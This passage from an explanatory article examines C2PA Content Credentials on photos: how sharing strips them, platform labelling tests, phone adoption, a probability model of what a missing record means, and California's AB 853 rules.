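If a photo has a valid record, the recipient can normally rely on its description of how the image was made, but still has to judge the caption and the scene. The recipient needs a checking tool to tell whether the record is valid. Young and colleagues point out that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, so a "cr" pin printed in the image doesn't show that the photo has a valid record.

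An invalid record is often less alarming than it looks. When Android Authority's reviewer attached one photo's record to another photo, Google Photos displayed "media information missing, modified, or unrecognized" and the public page reported tampering. But Google also lists innocent causes for errors. A bug may have caused an app to write the record badly, or the record may use a version of the standard that Google Photos doesn't support. Google's help page lists only versions 2.1 and 2.2, so a photo from a camera that uses an older version might fail the check. The sensible response to an error is to ask for the original file and try another tool.

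A missing record usually justifies no conclusion at all.

### How sharing destroys records

A screenshot is a new file that includes the picture but not the original file's manifest. Re-encoding a photo, as when a platform shrinks an upload, changes the data so that it no longer matches the hash. The recipient then sees an error if the platform copies the old manifest into the new file, or no record if it discards the manifest along with the other metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that most ways of uploading a file strip its credentials.

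All of this is technically avoidable. A platform could check the record when it receives a photo, resize the photo, and sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient. An invisible watermark in the picture could also point to a stored copy of the record. Young and colleagues consider watermarks useful for this because they survive most processing. However, Google Photos does not read records stored separately from the file, so its users would not benefit yet.

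People who know about the problem can avoid it by sending the original file. Sharing through Google Photos also keeps the record, according to Google.

### What platforms do with signed files

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed any notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and viewers had to open the description to see it.

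Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test that autumn. It posted 516 AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

IPTC traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. Instagram seemed to read an older metadata field for AI images but not C2PA manifests, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both but could interpret only OpenAI's simpler manifests, not Google's, so a platform can support the standard and still miss a valid record.

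The most recent test, from 21 September 2026, is in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these from empty accounts and looked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
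| X | 17 | 7 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 |
| All four | 59 | 36 |

The researchers could detect machine-readable signs of AI in 15 of the 17 files with free tools, so most of the misses were avoidable. Instagram did far better than in March, although the two tests used different files. But YouTube, which labelled everything from OpenAI in Indicator's March test, missed the one OpenAI video in September.

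The researchers then downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. TikTok consistently added signed information about its own AI labels, which shows that a platform can attach credentials to a file it has processed.

All these tests used AI-generated files, so they don't measure how often a genuine phone photo keeps its capture record. But a Pixel's manifest is the same kind of data as OpenAI's, so a platform that discards one probably discards the other.

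Instagram may be starting to treat camera photos differently. Google announced in May 2026 that Meta would label camera-captured media there, including Pixel photos. In December, AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) described a "Captured with a camera" label for verified photos, including those with minor edits. Meta also announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators fail to label, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

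A camera label would help even if Instagram still removed the record, but viewers would have to trust Instagram's report of the check because they couldn't repeat it themselves. Anyone who saved the photo and sent it elsewhere would also lose the proof.

### How many phones sign

Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, roughly a hundred times the number of dedicated cameras. Samsung accounts for around a fifth of those phones and Google for about 1%. That 1% is still about ten million phones, roughly the number of cameras the whole camera industry sells in a year. Since many of those cameras cannot sign photos, the Pixel 10 may already have brought Content Credentials to more people than all the professional camera models combined.

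Signed original photos are still a tiny share of all photos. Even if every new Pixel signed every photo, Pixels are only about 1% of new phones. Samsung sells far more phones, but they sign only AI edits. The Leitzphone signs original photos, but few people will buy such an expensive phone.

The share of phones that sign photos matters because a missing record can count against a picture only if nearly all real photos have one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that websites and apps must also widely preserve and read the records.

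### What a missing record tells a viewer

A simple calculation shows how common intact records would have to become. Let *p* be the share of images that are fake and *c* the share of genuine photos that reach the viewer with a capture record. Assume for now that no fake has one. Then:

chance that an image without a record is fake = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake and 900 genuine. If 1% of the genuine photos arrive with a record, 891 arrive without one. Fakes then make up 100 of the 991 images without records, or about 10%, which is almost exactly their share of all 1,000 images.

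| Genuine photos that arrive with a record | Genuine photos without one | Chance that an image without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 10% |
| 27% | 657 | 13% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

The chance that an image without a record is fake rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. With half of all genuine photos signed and intact, such an image is still much more likely to be real than fake. The 27% row is the case where phones sign 90% of genuine photos but only 30% of those records survive sharing. Signing almost every photo would then achieve very little, so platforms matter as much as phone makers.

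The numbers are invented, and a viewer should start with a higher *p* for a sensational picture from an anonymous account. But if half of such pictures are fake and 1% of the genuine ones have records, a missing record still raises the chance that a picture is fake only from 50% to 50.3%.

A missing record can mean more when the photo should have one. Suppose a newspaper asks a reader for the original file of an unedited photo, and the reader says it came from a Pixel 10. Nearly every genuine photo of that kind should have a record, so a missing one needs explaining. Android Authority suggests being wary of a photo that has no capture record if its EXIF data name a Pixel 10. The reason may be innocent, such as an editing program dropping the record.

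### Why a valid record helps sooner

A valid record can help a photographer even when few other people have signing phones. In the first row of the table, only nine of the 900 genuine photos have records, but the viewer can accept all nine as camera photos. A tenant who photographs a leaking ceiling with a signing phone can send the landlord the original file, and the landlord can check it whatever phones the other tenants own.

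This advantage depends on fakes not having capture records, but a fake can get one if someone compromises a phone or photographs a screen. Suppose one of the 100 fakes gets a valid record this way. If only nine genuine photos have records, one in ten signed images is fake, and a record doesn't help the viewer judge whether an image is genuine. If 810 genuine photos have records, only one in 811 signed images is fake.

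Forged records are probably much rarer than this today. When a larger number of honest people sign their photos, a valid record becomes more informative overall, but forging one doesn't get any harder.

### Apple, old phones and people who cannot sign

The iPhone limits how common C2PA capture records can become. If iPhones took a fifth of all genuine photos and every other camera signed its photos, *c* could not exceed 80%. Even if every record survived, an image without one would have only a 36% chance of being fake. Tools could also accept Apple's reference images, but this would add few photos as long as owners have to choose the mode in advance.

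People also keep their phones for years. If every new phone signed all its photos starting tomorrow, and owners replaced their phones every four years, only half of the phones in use would sign photos after two years. Older photos would remain a problem for much longer, because a new phone can't give a photo from 2015 a capture record, and such photos often resurface in the news.

The most serious objection is about people whose genuine photos have no record. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labelling at the Open University, warned in The Washington Post of a "potential dystopia" in which everyone has to mistrust all photos and videos until someone authenticates them. The table shows why suspicion of these people could grow as more photos have records. When 90% of genuine photos have one, a viewer who rejects every image without a record catches all 100 fakes but also rejects 90 genuine photos.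 At 99%, the viewer wrongly rejects only nine, but the people who took them face much stronger suspicion.

People with old or cheap phones would be overrepresented among the nine, as would people who have to send pictures through apps that strip metadata. Someone filming soldiers might delete all metadata for safety. Opponents would want to dismiss what these people show, as with the footage from Syria that Gregory recalls, and a rule of "no record, no trust" would give them another excuse.

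This is a good reason to treat a valid record as evidence in a photo's favour without treating a missing one as evidence against it. Viewers may not make this distinction, since labels on some items also seem to change how people judge the rest (the implied truth effect). Newsrooms and courts can at least make it a rule, and keep using witnesses, other footage and the sender's history.

### California's AB 853

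California will soon require platforms to handle these records, and will later require new cameras and phones to offer them. California enacted the law on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

The platform rules take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and standalone search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the previous year. These platforms must detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, a description C2PA seems to fit.

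The duties cover camera photos as well as AI images. PolicyRisk explains that a platform's notice must name the AI system or capture device and state whether there is a digital signature. Users must be able to inspect the data in the app, download a copy of the file that includes it, or follow a link to it. Platforms also must not knowingly strip the data or signatures where keeping them is technically feasible. That condition may matter because a company could argue that it cannot preserve the original signature on a photo it has resized.

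The device rules start on 1 January 2028. According to National Law Review, manufacturers must let owners include a hidden disclosure of the device, time and date in what they capture. AGORA's summary adds that devices must embed it by default. An opt-in mode like Apple's would therefore probably not be enough on its own, and Samsung would have to add information to ordinary photos as well as AI edits. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

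The European Union has focused on AI output. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. This requirement does not oblige cameras to sign genuine photos.

The California Legislature (2025) hoped that its rules would allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". That will take longer than the dates suggest because, according to the Legislature's digest, the device rules apply only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onwards. A phone bought in 2027 will be exempt, and its owner may still be taking photos with it in the 2030s.
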